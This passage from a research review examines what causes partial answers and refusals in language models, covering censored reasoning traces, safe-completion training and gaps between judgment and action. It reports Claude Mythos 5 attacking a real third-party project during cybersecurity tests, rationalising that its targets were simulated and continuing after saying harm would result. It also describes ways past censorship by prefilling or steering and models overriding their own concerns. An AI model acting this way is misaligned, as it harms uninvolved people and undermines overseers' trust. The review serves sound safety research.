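For most requests, then, the outcome seems to form by the end of the prompt or early in the trace. A repair could target that point instead of the handover. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a repair that trains an unsafe model to predict, from its own vectors, how likely a safer model is to refuse. The study reports that this made the model safer without harming its reasoning.

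### Empty traces on political questions

Sometimes a model skips its reasoning trace. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested three models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They used 513 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 that the Chinese government would probably find objectionable.

| Model size | Harmful: refused | Harmful: trace skipped | Political: refused | Political: trace skipped |
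|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.6% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| 7B | 23.0% | 5.1% | 32.4% | 75.3% |
| 32B | 25.7% | 2.9% | 43.6% | 74.8% |

The models left the reasoning trace empty in at least 95% of their refusals of political requests, compared with 10% to 19% of their refusals of harmful requests. For another 33% to 44% of the political requests, the models also left the trace empty but answered. Those answers often matched the government's position.

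The omissions don't reflect missing knowledge. After the token that opens the trace, these models write a single line break to start reasoning or a double one to skip it. Cyberey and Evans used the difference between the probabilities of these two line breaks to find a direction for skipping, then steered the 7B model away from it. As they steered more strongly, its answer about Taiwan changed from the official One China position to acknowledging that the matter is complex, and finally to recognizing Taiwan as an independent nation.

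The empty trace seems to be more a sign of the policy than a cause of refusal. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 answers from a 70B distilled model, half of them refusals. The trace was empty in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the answers with an empty trace were refusals. When the researchers forced an empty trace on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three.

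Rager and colleagues also report that an empty trace raised the logit of "Sorry" relative to "Okay". They divided the difference between the two logits with an empty trace by the difference with a normal trace and got 3.43. This ratio supports their conclusion only if "Sorry" already had the higher logit with a normal trace. If "Okay" had the higher logit, a ratio above 1 would mean that the empty trace made "Sorry" less likely.

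The pattern of an empty trace and a stock reply is too regular to be a model faltering. We would expect it from a firmly trained policy, which the model carries out by leaving the trace empty. The policy is still easy to get around and, like the refusals Qi and colleagues studied, depends heavily on the first few tokens. When the researchers started the 70B model's trace with words such as "I know that", the model described the Tiananmen Square protests in detail.

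Political questions also come close to a test that studies of the refusal direction lack, because many are prohibited without being harmful. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models assist with information operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the benign requests and 83% of those critical of China. But a sensitive name or date might be enough to trigger DeepSeek's response, so this large difference doesn't prove that the model applies a rule.

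A model can also retain such a policy without showing it. The company Perplexity fine-tuned a 70B version of R1 to remove the censorship. Rager and colleagues found ten groups of politically sensitive topics that this model refused when its weights were rounded to 8 bits to save memory, but not at full precision. The 8-bit version produced the familiar empty trace and stock reply. This is good evidence that the policy persisted and that fine-tuning had probably only hidden it. It also shows how little a model's text can reveal, since the full-precision answers gave no sign of the policy.

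R1 doesn't always go silent on these topics. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes traces in which R1 restates the official view of Taiwan and adds that "we must accurately convey" the One China principle. Here the model writes out the policy and follows it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for nearly all of 99 heavily censored topics, R1's traces contained more of the relevant keywords than its answers did. Traces often restate the question, so we would need the same count on neutral topics to tell how much of the gap is due to censorship.

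Software outside the model can also cut off political answers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent whose summary of Rager and colleagues' research stopped abruptly, followed by a stock refusal in Chinese and the stop reason "error". That stop reason suggests, but doesn't prove, that the provider's systems intervened.

### Concern in the trace, help in the answer

Many traces voice concern about a request before the model helps with it. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, classified 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces by four open models. Several of their 16 labels describe ways of getting past a concern:

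- Refusal suppression: the model recognises that it should refuse but continues.
- Constraint reframing: it recasts the request as something permissible.
- Intent rationalisation: it attributes a harmless motive to the user.
- Performative safety: it adds a warning while providing the harmful content.

The model usually reached harmful content without first voicing concern, although its wording in refusal suppression seems to fit the weak-enforcement reading. In 70% of the traces that reached such content, the five preceding sentences contained no warning or justification. Only 8.5% of all sentences expressed caution, for example by noting a risk or suggesting a safer alternative.

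These figures can't show how often concern leads to refusal, because Kakkar and colleagues selected only traces that an earlier project had rated harmful or partly harmful. Some labels also depend on what the model does next. A sentence warning that an activity is illegal is labeled risk acknowledgement if the model then refuses, and performative safety if it helps. The second label therefore isn't independent evidence that the warning was insincere.

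Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned most of the labels. People labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces and agreed with one another fairly well. The researchers checked Claude's work by comparing how often each label occurred in the human and machine sets. The frequencies were similar, but that doesn't show that Claude labelled individual sentences correctly.

Ri and colleagues tested whether written hesitation affects the answer. They used three language models to find places where a reasoning trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards help. They cut the trace before and after each switch and sampled 100 answers from both points. Refusals should have become less common after a switch from refusal to help.

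About 74% of the switches came when the outcome was already locked, meaning that at least 95% of the answers sampled before the switch were refusals or at least 95% were not. Most of the written wavering was therefore unlikely to change what the model did. Wavering in a trace that ends with the model helping is weak evidence of a close decision, since the model may have been almost certain to help all along.

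But the words of a trace can matter a great deal. In the distilled models, the opening sentences that determined the outcome mostly restated the request and showed no sign of hesitation.

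## Partial answers that come from training or from not knowing

Models sometimes give partial answers even when they have no tendency to refuse. The developer may have trained the model to give general information and leave out the dangerous details, or the model may not know the details. In either case, the missing details are not evidence of a weakly enforced prohibition.

### Training a model to help in part

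OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a sensitive request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that replaced this in GPT-5. The paper illustrates the problem with the old method using two requests for the same technical details about igniting firework material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise, and refused a slightly more suspicious version in one sentence.

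Safe-completion training judges the answer rather than the request. It begins with a reasoning model that receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, and writes a reasoning trace and an answer. The model in training then learns to produce that trace and answer from the request alone. These examples teach it to choose between three responses:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
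- a safe completion, which gives high-level guidance without operational details, if the content is restricted but not banned outright
- a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives, if even partial help would be unsafe.

Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h × s

Here s measures how well the answer keeps to the policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for none, and h measures helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something safe that serves the user's goal. The scores in this example are invented:

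| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation without the details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The general explanation receives six times as much reward as the bare refusal. A model that had learned this thoroughly would almost always explain how pins and springs hold a padlock shut and then stop. It would be firmly enforcing a policy that allows partial answers.

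As the last row shows, because the penalty is graded, a small violation can raise the total reward if it adds enough helpfulness. A model could therefore learn to reveal a borderline detail, depending on how the scoring models grade such cases. If it does, the flaw is in the reward, because the model is doing what it was trained to do.

OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing along with the training. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse requests for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Now it is supposed to consider whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A user who asks about the most effective strategies of car thieves can get a broad overview of commonly known methods, but no more. The model should still refuse a user who openly states a harmful aim, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

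In response to the engineering version of the firework request, GPT-5 declines to give the details, then recommends professional standards and offers a circuit template without numbers. The training rewards both parts of this answer, so the mix need not reflect a conflict between refusing and helping.

### What safe-completion training changed

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. One pair differed only in the type of safety training. The other consisted of o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

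| | Judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

An automated grader measured larger safety differences between o3 and GPT-5, with GPT-5 safer by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety when the intent was unclear and made little difference otherwise, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity.

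In the controlled pair, helpfulness scores for safe answers to malicious requests also rose by over one point on a four-point scale. A model can gain a point without doing any of the task, because a bare refusal scores 1 and an answer that offers only safety education scores 2.

The unsafe answers became milder too. On prompts about biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A graded penalty should have this effect. So when GPT-5 does break the policy, it may well give the kind of watered-down answer that counts as a sign of conflict under the weak-enforcement reading.

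Anthropic moved in the same direction as OpenAI. According to Yuan and colleagues, it reported that in training Claude 3.7 Sonnet it preferred answers that both followed policy and were more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. It uses steering to add these to refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. An observer should therefore consider how a model was trained before interpreting a partial answer. Deliberate training is a strong rival explanation for partial answers from GPT-5, but a much weaker one for those from o3.

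### What the developers' published policies allow

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 version, presents five values, two of which bear on partial answers. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries, and honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that quietly left out a dangerous step and presented the rest as complete would minimise harm but would not be honest.

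Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Model Spec with its predecessor and found the two similar in practice, with the same absolute prohibitions. The new version has more guidance on requests that are ambiguous or that the user might later regret. In these cases, the model should ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. Such an offer can look like deflection even when the request breaks no rule.

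Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is more explicit about partial help. Claude may help with only part of a task, but it should be open about declining the rest and should not pass off a watered-down result as its best effort. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons for declining. If it followed these rules perfectly, it would tell users about every deliberate omission, so any gap it didn't mention would have another cause.

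No model follows its developer's published policy perfectly. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". An observer can learn from the policy which partial answers the developer wanted, but not whether training produced them.

### What users prefer and what models do

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues compared five ways of responding to a request: a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. Each of 480 participants in the United States rated eight answers that GPT-4o had written in advance. The researchers asked participants to adopt a benign or malicious motive for each question.

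Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their assigned motive. Partial compliance came next, and it lowered ratings on measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a bare refusal did. The ratings depended most on whether the answer matched what the participant expected, and the motive made almost no difference. Participants playing a malicious role may not have reacted as real malicious users would.

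Models seldom partially complied, although people preferred this to the other types of refusal. Zheng and colleagues used their own neutral questions and 440 others that sounded harmful, with and without a motive, to test nine models. GPT-4o classified the answers. Partial compliance was less common than the other types of refusal, and it was the rarest type when the motive was malicious.

Part of the reason may lie in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Most of the six tested, including GPT-4o acting as a judge, ranked answers differently when the motive was malicious. Partial compliance often ranked last among the refusals, while several reward models ranked bare refusals first for malicious requests. These were mostly public reward models, so we can't infer from them what OpenAI or Anthropic rewarded. But the nine models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7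 Sonnet, all predate GPT-5, and there is little sign that developers trained models of that generation to give vague answers without saying so.

Counts of partial compliance can miss partial help that models were trained to give. GPT-5's firework answer contains an explicit refusal, so it would not qualify as partial compliance under Zheng and colleagues' definition. Under the taxonomy in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, it would probably count as a refusal with a substantive alternative. Li and colleagues' 4% figure for partial compliance therefore leaves out the many refusals that came with such an alternative, which they link to safe-completion training. The low figure shows only that models rarely deliver part of exactly what a harmful request asks for.

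Compliance also depends heavily on the topic. Models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes and 92% of those about sex-related crimes, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice.

### What a stated reason reveals

When a model declines all or part of a request, it often says why. Li and colleagues sorted the refusals of 16 models by the reason given:

| Reason given | Share of refusals | What the model says |
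|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 70% | the act is harmful, improper or illegal |
| None | 23% | no substantive reason |
| Policy | 6% | its guidelines or programming forbid it |
| Inability | 1% | it lacks the access, knowledge or capacity |

Reasons that cite a policy would be the best evidence of a learned rule if taken literally, but they are rare. A model that gives an ethical reason may still be following a learned rule, because developers write policies largely to prevent harm, and a model trained on such a policy may learn its justification along with its prohibitions. Mentioning guidelines also doesn't establish that the model consulted any, since it may have learned the phrase from example refusals.

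The reasons in a model's refusals can change while its weights stay the same. When the researchers turned on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, the share of refusals without a reason fell from 18% to 9%, and the share with an ethical reason rose from 75% to 83%. Generating a reasoning trace may have added reasons to refusals that would otherwise have lacked them, so the shift probably doesn't mean that half of the model's unexplained prohibitions became moral ones.

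Classification errors probably don't explain much of this pattern, because the judge model agreed with human annotators on the reason in 72 of 77 refusals. Each model's style also stayed much the same when 13 of the models answered a partly different set of requests. The rates of features such as apologies and moral criticism changed by 3.4 percentage points on average. The reason a model gives is therefore fairly good evidence of how that model tends to talk when it refuses, but much weaker evidence of a rule. Haiku, for example, refused a question about detecting bombs on the grounds that it doesn't help people make bombs.

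Inability is rarely the reason given in this data because all the requests were harmful. It is a common reason with ordinary questions, and often a true one, but "I can't" could mean either that the model lacks the answer or that it is withholding it.

### The default "can't answer" circuit

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when it lacks an answer. They asked it which sport Michael Jordan plays and asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. Haiku answered "Basketball" for Jordan and said it could find no record of a sports figure called Batkin.

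One might expect ignorance to activate a signal that stops the answer. The graphs suggest the reverse, that not answering is the default and knowledge switches it off:

1. Features that respond to any question from a user activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promote a reply such as "I apologize, but I cannot".
2. A familiar name activates features for known entities and known answers.
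3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku gives the answer.
4. With an unfamiliar name, nothing suppresses them, so Haiku declines.

To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features or suppressed the "can't answer" features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin. Either change made Haiku name a sport, usually chess. Haiku had no information about Batkin, so the intervention had removed its caution without adding any knowledge.

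The same failure can happen without an intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though Haiku did not know a suitable paper. This circuit seems to depend heavily on recognising a name, which is different from knowing a fact about it.

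A half-familiar subject might only partly suppress the default, so the answer could start confidently and then back away. This is a guess, since the published cases concern clear answers and clear refusals. If it is right, a harmless question could produce the same visible hesitation as a weak prohibition.

Refusals for safety and refusals for missing information may also be hard to tell apart by their internal signals, because they share some of the features that Joad and colleagues found.

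### Giving up partway through an answer

A model's prospects of success can also change while it writes. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, built a system that monitors this and stops an answer that is likely to fail. In its simplest form, the quantity it estimates is

V_t = P(the final answer will be correct | the question and the first t tokens)

The system stops as soon as V_t falls below a threshold. The threshold represents the value of not answering, which can be useful when, for example, a human expert can take over. If the threshold is 0.3 and successive estimates are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the answer ends at the third estimate, possibly in the middle of a calculation.

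The estimates come from a small network that reads the model's internal vectors. The researchers tested it on mathematics problems with two models. On a difficult set, Microsoft's Phi-3 answered only 16% correctly. When the system withheld nine out of ten answers, 64% of the rest were correct, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

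These results show that a model's vectors contain information about whether it will succeed, and that this information improves as the answer develops. They don't show that ordinary chat models use this information when they hedge or stop, because the stopping rule was added to the models tested. Davidov and colleagues also applied their method to avoiding toxic text. Two such systems could therefore stop at the same word, one because the answer was probably wrong and the other because it was becoming offensive.

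### Inconsistent refusals of harmless questions

Factual questions are a useful comparison because models refuse some of them even though nobody would want to prohibit the answer. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked six models from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families about events between 2002 and 2024. The questions concerned closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which are well documented, scores of professional basketball games, which get less coverage, and winning lottery numbers, which are very obscure.

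The GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly refused questions they were likely to get wrong. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused lottery questions most often and share-index questions least often, which closely matched how inaccurate it was on each type of question. Two smaller Gemini models never refused and gave wrong lottery numbers instead.

Refusals generally rose with difficulty, but they didn't seem to follow a fixed rule. The models often explained that an event was too long ago, yet they didn't always refuse when the same reason applied. Some of this inconsistency may come from chance, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.2 where they could. The models may also have relied on a graded sense of familiarity, as Haiku seems to, and given the year as a plausible explanation.

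The models' uncertainty about the facts explains these answers better than a weakly enforced rule against discussing old events. Someone who applied the weak-enforcement reading might infer such a rule because the models stated a reason and refused only some of the time.

Refusals can also come from training and ignorance together. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, refused most questions about the less well-covered facts, and its accuracy on all three subjects was close to zero. Davidson and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained it to refuse such questions. If so, Nano has something like a rule about when to admit ignorance.

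None of the models refused when asked only to judge whether a candidate answer was correct. Gemini models often claimed to "check" a database first, although as far as the researchers know, they had no access to one. Models could therefore refuse to answer a question but give a confident verdict on a candidate answer to it.

### Telling the explanations apart

A single partial answer rarely identifies its cause, but the three explanations predict different reactions when an experimenter changes the request.

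| Change to the request | Weakly enforced rule | Trained partial help | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same information, more harmful purpose | more refusals | same details missing, or a refusal if the aim is explicit | little change |
| Same harm, more obscure subject | little change | little change | more gaps, guesses or admissions of ignorance |
| Same request, different wording | a mix of full answers and refusals | same kind of detail missing | same facts missing, or varying guesses |

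**One test varies the harm and holds the difficulty fixed.** The paired motives that Zheng and colleagues wrote suit this test because the question and the knowledge needed to answer it stay the same. In the padlock example, one version could come from an instructor preparing a locksmithing class and the other from someone who wants to get into the neighbour's shed. If the model gives the instructor correct and complete directions, a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap in the other answer. The test is less good at separating a weak rule from partial help that the model was trained to give, since a developer may want the model to tell the instructor more. Adding an irrelevant motive of similar length would check whether the extra text alone changes the answer.

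To help distinguish a prohibition from missing knowledge, an experimenter could vary how familiar the subject is while holding the harm fixed. For example, they could ask how to open a very common padlock, a rare one and one that doesn't exist. The harm is about the same in each case, so a prohibition should affect all three answers similarly, whereas missing knowledge should leave larger gaps in the answer about the rare lock. The invented lock tests whether the model guesses. If the model gives detailed directions for it, a complete answer about the rare lock doesn't prove that the model knows that lock. Harmless questions about the same locks, such as how many pins each has, would show how familiar the model is with them.

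Another test is to reword the request several times and compare what the replies leave out. Suppose a full answer contains five details and each reply omits two. There are ten possible pairs, so if the omissions were random, the chance that four further replies would all omit the same pair as the first is (1/10)⁴, or one in 10,000. Repeatedly omitting the same pair would therefore count against a rule that only sometimes takes effect. It could still result from either policy or ignorance, because a model that never learned two of the details would omit them every time. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to check what the missing details have in common. Those omitted because of a policy should be the ones that make the answer usable, while those omitted out of ignorance should be obscure. If the missing details fit both descriptions, only the other tests can help.

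The rewordings need to keep the apparent intent constant. The two firework requests asked for the same information, but o3 answered one and refused the other because its phrasing was suspicious. An experimenter who treated them as neutral rewordings would mistake this difference for random instability.

Another approach is to show the model the missing detail and ask whether it is correct, so that the model doesn't have to produce it. This can overstate what the model knows, because a model that recognises the missing detail might still have been unable to write it. In training experiments with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. The gap appears in commercial models too. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of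 incorrect ones.

The experimenter also has to include false candidates, because some models agree with almost anything. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini accepted 91% of the true statements but rejected only 43% of the false ones. Its average of 67% is not far above the 50% it would get by always agreeing. If a model refuses to judge the candidates, that suggests a restriction on the topic, since no model refused this kind of question when the facts were harmless.

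With an open model, researchers can also suppress the refusal direction, see whether the missing detail appears, and check that it is correct. A correct detail shows that the model had learned it and that something related to refusal was blocking it. If the detail is wrong, the model may only have become more likely to guess, as when Haiku answered that Michael Batkin played chess.

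## What models call wrong and then do anyway

If models enforce some rules only weakly, they should sometimes help with acts that they call wrong when asked to judge them. Researchers can test this without looking inside a model, by asking it to judge an act in one conversation and to help with the act in another. Several models show a gap between their judgments and their behaviour, and in some areas it is large. But the gap may not come from weakly enforced rules, because a model may identify an act as wrong without having a rule against helping with it, as with the unsafe medical requests that Gemma answered.

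### Two versions of the same scenario

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) compares how five open models judge harms with whether they help commit them: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Mistral Nemo, Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek R1. It uses 20 scenarios in each of seven domains. Every scenario has an analytical version, which asks the model to identify a harm and recommend protections, and an operational version, which asks it to help commit the same harm. Each model answered each version three times at temperature 0.7, giving 4,200 answers.

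Gemma 3, one of the five models tested, also judged the answers, scoring each from 1 to 5 for how well it identified the harm and again for how much harmful guidance it gave. Bugaud counted an answer as help if it scored at least 3 for guidance. Each domain had 100 pairings of one model with one scenario. A pairing counted as "hypocrisy" if the model scored at least 4 for identifying the harm in the analytical version and its answer to the operational version counted as help.

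| Domain | Strong refusals | Help (score 3 or more) | Help (score 4 or more) | Harm identified, help given (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 91.3% | 14.7% | 1.7% | 4% (1 to 8) |
| Corruption | 80.3% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 13% (7 to 20) |
| Environmental crime | 76.3% | 24.7% | 0.7% | 14% (8 to 21) |
| Elections | 85.3% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 14% (8 to 21) |
| Labour | 46.3% | 49.7% | 5.7% | 39% (29 to 49) |
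| Scientific fraud | 43.7% | 69.7% | 21.7% | 53% (43 to 63) |
| Surveillance | 20.0% | 85.7% | 56.7% | 79% (71 to 87) |

The intervals for trafficking and surveillance are far apart, so chance can't explain the difference. But the intervals don't account for errors by the judge or for the effect of wording, since each version of a scenario was worded only one way.

The threshold for help matters most for the domains in the middle of the table. In labour, raising it from 3 to 4 cuts the share of answers that count as help from 49.7% to 5.7%, so nearly nine in ten of the helpful answers scored exactly 3. Many of these would probably count as partial compliance elsewhere. Surveillance stays at the top at either threshold. Bugaud did not recalculate the last column with the higher threshold, but its figures would certainly be lower in some domains. In labour, for instance, 39% of pairings could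 hardly qualify if only 5.7% of answers did.

In most domains, the percentages of strong refusals and helpful answers add up to more than 100%. If both figures describe the operational requests, as they appear to, at least 6% of the trafficking answers and 13% of the scientific fraud answers counted as both strong refusals and substantive guidance. Either the models produced a fair number of mixed answers, or the judge scored some answers inconsistently.

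A second judge, Llama 3.3, rescored 140 answers. The two judges agreed 94.9% of the time on whether an answer counted as help, but gave the same guidance score only 63% of the time. The rescoring apparently did not cover the scores for identifying the harm, which are the other half of the comparison. Bugaud considers the lack of any human check the study's most serious limitation.

The analytical prompts are also a problem because they reveal that there is a harm to find. A model that takes the role of an auditor and lists civil liberties violations has shown that it can criticise a plan on request. It might not have called the plan wrong if asked a neutral question, or noticed the harm while designing the surveillance system. It would be better to ask the model whether each plan is acceptable and include some harmless plans.

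Bugaud also ran the scenarios on five closed models through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. On average, the models helped in 16.4% of scientific fraud cases, 9.4% of surveillance cases and below 4% of cases in every other domain. Claude Opus 4.7 helped in 0.2% of cases. A model that recognises a harm and declines to help is acting on its judgment, so these refusals don't show the gap between knowledge and action that Bugaud sees here too. Copilot's own filters and instructions may also have lowered the rates. In 22 cases Copilot returned nothing after three attempts, and Bugaud counted these as refusals, although software outside the model could have been responsible.

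### One uneven rule or several narrow ones

The open models' results have at least two interpretations. The models may have a general rule against helping with wrongdoing, which they apply firmly to trafficking and weakly to surveillance. Or they may have learned from ordinary text what people consider wrong, but learned to refuse only in the areas their safety training covered. In the second case, they have no rule about surveillance, rather than a weakly applied one.

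The interpretations differ in how refusals should depend on the model's own judgment within a domain. Let p be the probability that the model refuses a request in domain d, and let w be how wrong the model rates the act when asked separately. A simple way to relate them is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a_d + b_d · w

Here a_d is the general tendency to refuse in that domain, and b_d measures how strongly refusal follows judgment. If the model learned a general rule but follows it unevenly, b_d should be positive in every domain, even where a_d is so low that the model usually helps. If it learned narrow rules, b_d should be close to zero wherever it had no refusal training.

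Bugaud's results hint at both general and narrow rules. Among surveillance requests, the models helped least with those about dissent (73.3%) and most with those about workplaces (93.3%). If they also rated the surveillance of dissidents as worse, a general rule could explain the difference. Among labour requests, they helped with none of those about exploiting migrants but 84.4% of those about monitoring workers. That large a gap looks more like a narrow rule about one topic, although the requests also differed in style. Mistral Nemo provided surveillance designs in all 60 of its answers, so it is hard to tell whether it has learned any rule against providing them.

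The four domains where models help least all have dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies in the United States, whereas surveillance and scientific fraud do not. This pattern would fit narrow rules if developers wrote their refusal examples mainly about recognised crimes. But Bugaud chose the seven domains partly for their differing legal status, and they also differ in how often people write about them. Evidence from inside models is also mixed, since refusal seems to draw on much less of the available moral information in OLMo-3 than in Llama-3.1-8B.

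Training experiments could better distinguish the interpretations. Researchers could teach a model to refuse only trafficking requests, then check whether it also began to refuse surveillance requests that it judged equally wrong. If refusals spread in line with the model's judgments, it would have learned something general. If they spread only to similarly worded requests, or not at all, narrow rules would be the better explanation.

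Bugaud proposes replacing telling words such as "bribe" with synonyms, to check whether the models react to the words alone. Another proposal is to remove the user's claimed role. In 81% of the operational prompts, the user claimed to be an official, manager or other authority, and 47% used the language of engineering. If models refused the surveillance requests without this framing, they would have had a rule against them all along that the framing kept from taking effect.

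### Mythos 5 and the real target

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found a gap between judgment and action in a much more consequential setting. During its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on a software project run by people unconnected to the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general release models were off.

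Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated, so it might have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a task becomes too long for a model to keep in full, the model writes a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added as many as 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it direct questions about the target.

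With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. (Järviniemi and colleagues also counted preparations for an attack as continuing.)

When the researchers added a section that explicitly said not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. They find these failures concerning, but the 22 runs in which the instruction worked are at least as informative for assessing the weak-enforcement reading. A direct prohibition usually stopped the model, whereas facts that made the attack wrong did not. Mythos 5 may therefore have had a fairly effective tendency to obey stated limits, without a comparable rule against harming real people during a task.

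Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would cause real harm. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

It is also unclear whether a model, while acting, relies on the judgment it gives in a separate conversation. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of its task, it became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

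Mythos 5's arguments that the target was simulated were often poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such files. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, all of which favoured that conclusion. They consider this evidence of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of completing the task, but lack the training information to confirm it. If they are right, Mythos 5 may have argued itself out of its judgment in some runs. In those runs, it would have misapplied a rule against harming people rather than enforced it weakly.

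Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that training may have taught the model to answer direct questions correctly without carrying over to long, difficult tasks. This resembles the idea of narrow rules, except that the training is limited to certain settings rather than certain topics.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that timing matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company replayed the incident from different points. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic hypothesizes that the model builds up a kind of momentum, which could explain why the institute's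 clarifications, which came just before a key step, had no effect. But timing may not be the only difference, because Anthropic edited the model's own reasoning, and a worry there may carry more weight than a fact in a summary.

Holding back is no clearer evidence of a rule than going ahead. In another 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. But GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, not harm. Newer Claude models more often cited harm or the limits of the task, but they also more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much the models' values had improved.

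### Can models predict their own refusals?

A model with a clear rule might be able to predict which requests it will refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. The requests ranged from clearly safe (level 1) to clearly harmful (level 5). Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then responded to it in a new conversation. The main analysis counted answers that declined part of a request as refusals.

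| Share of predictions that were correct | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Usually answered, sometimes refused | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Usually refused, sometimes answered | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |

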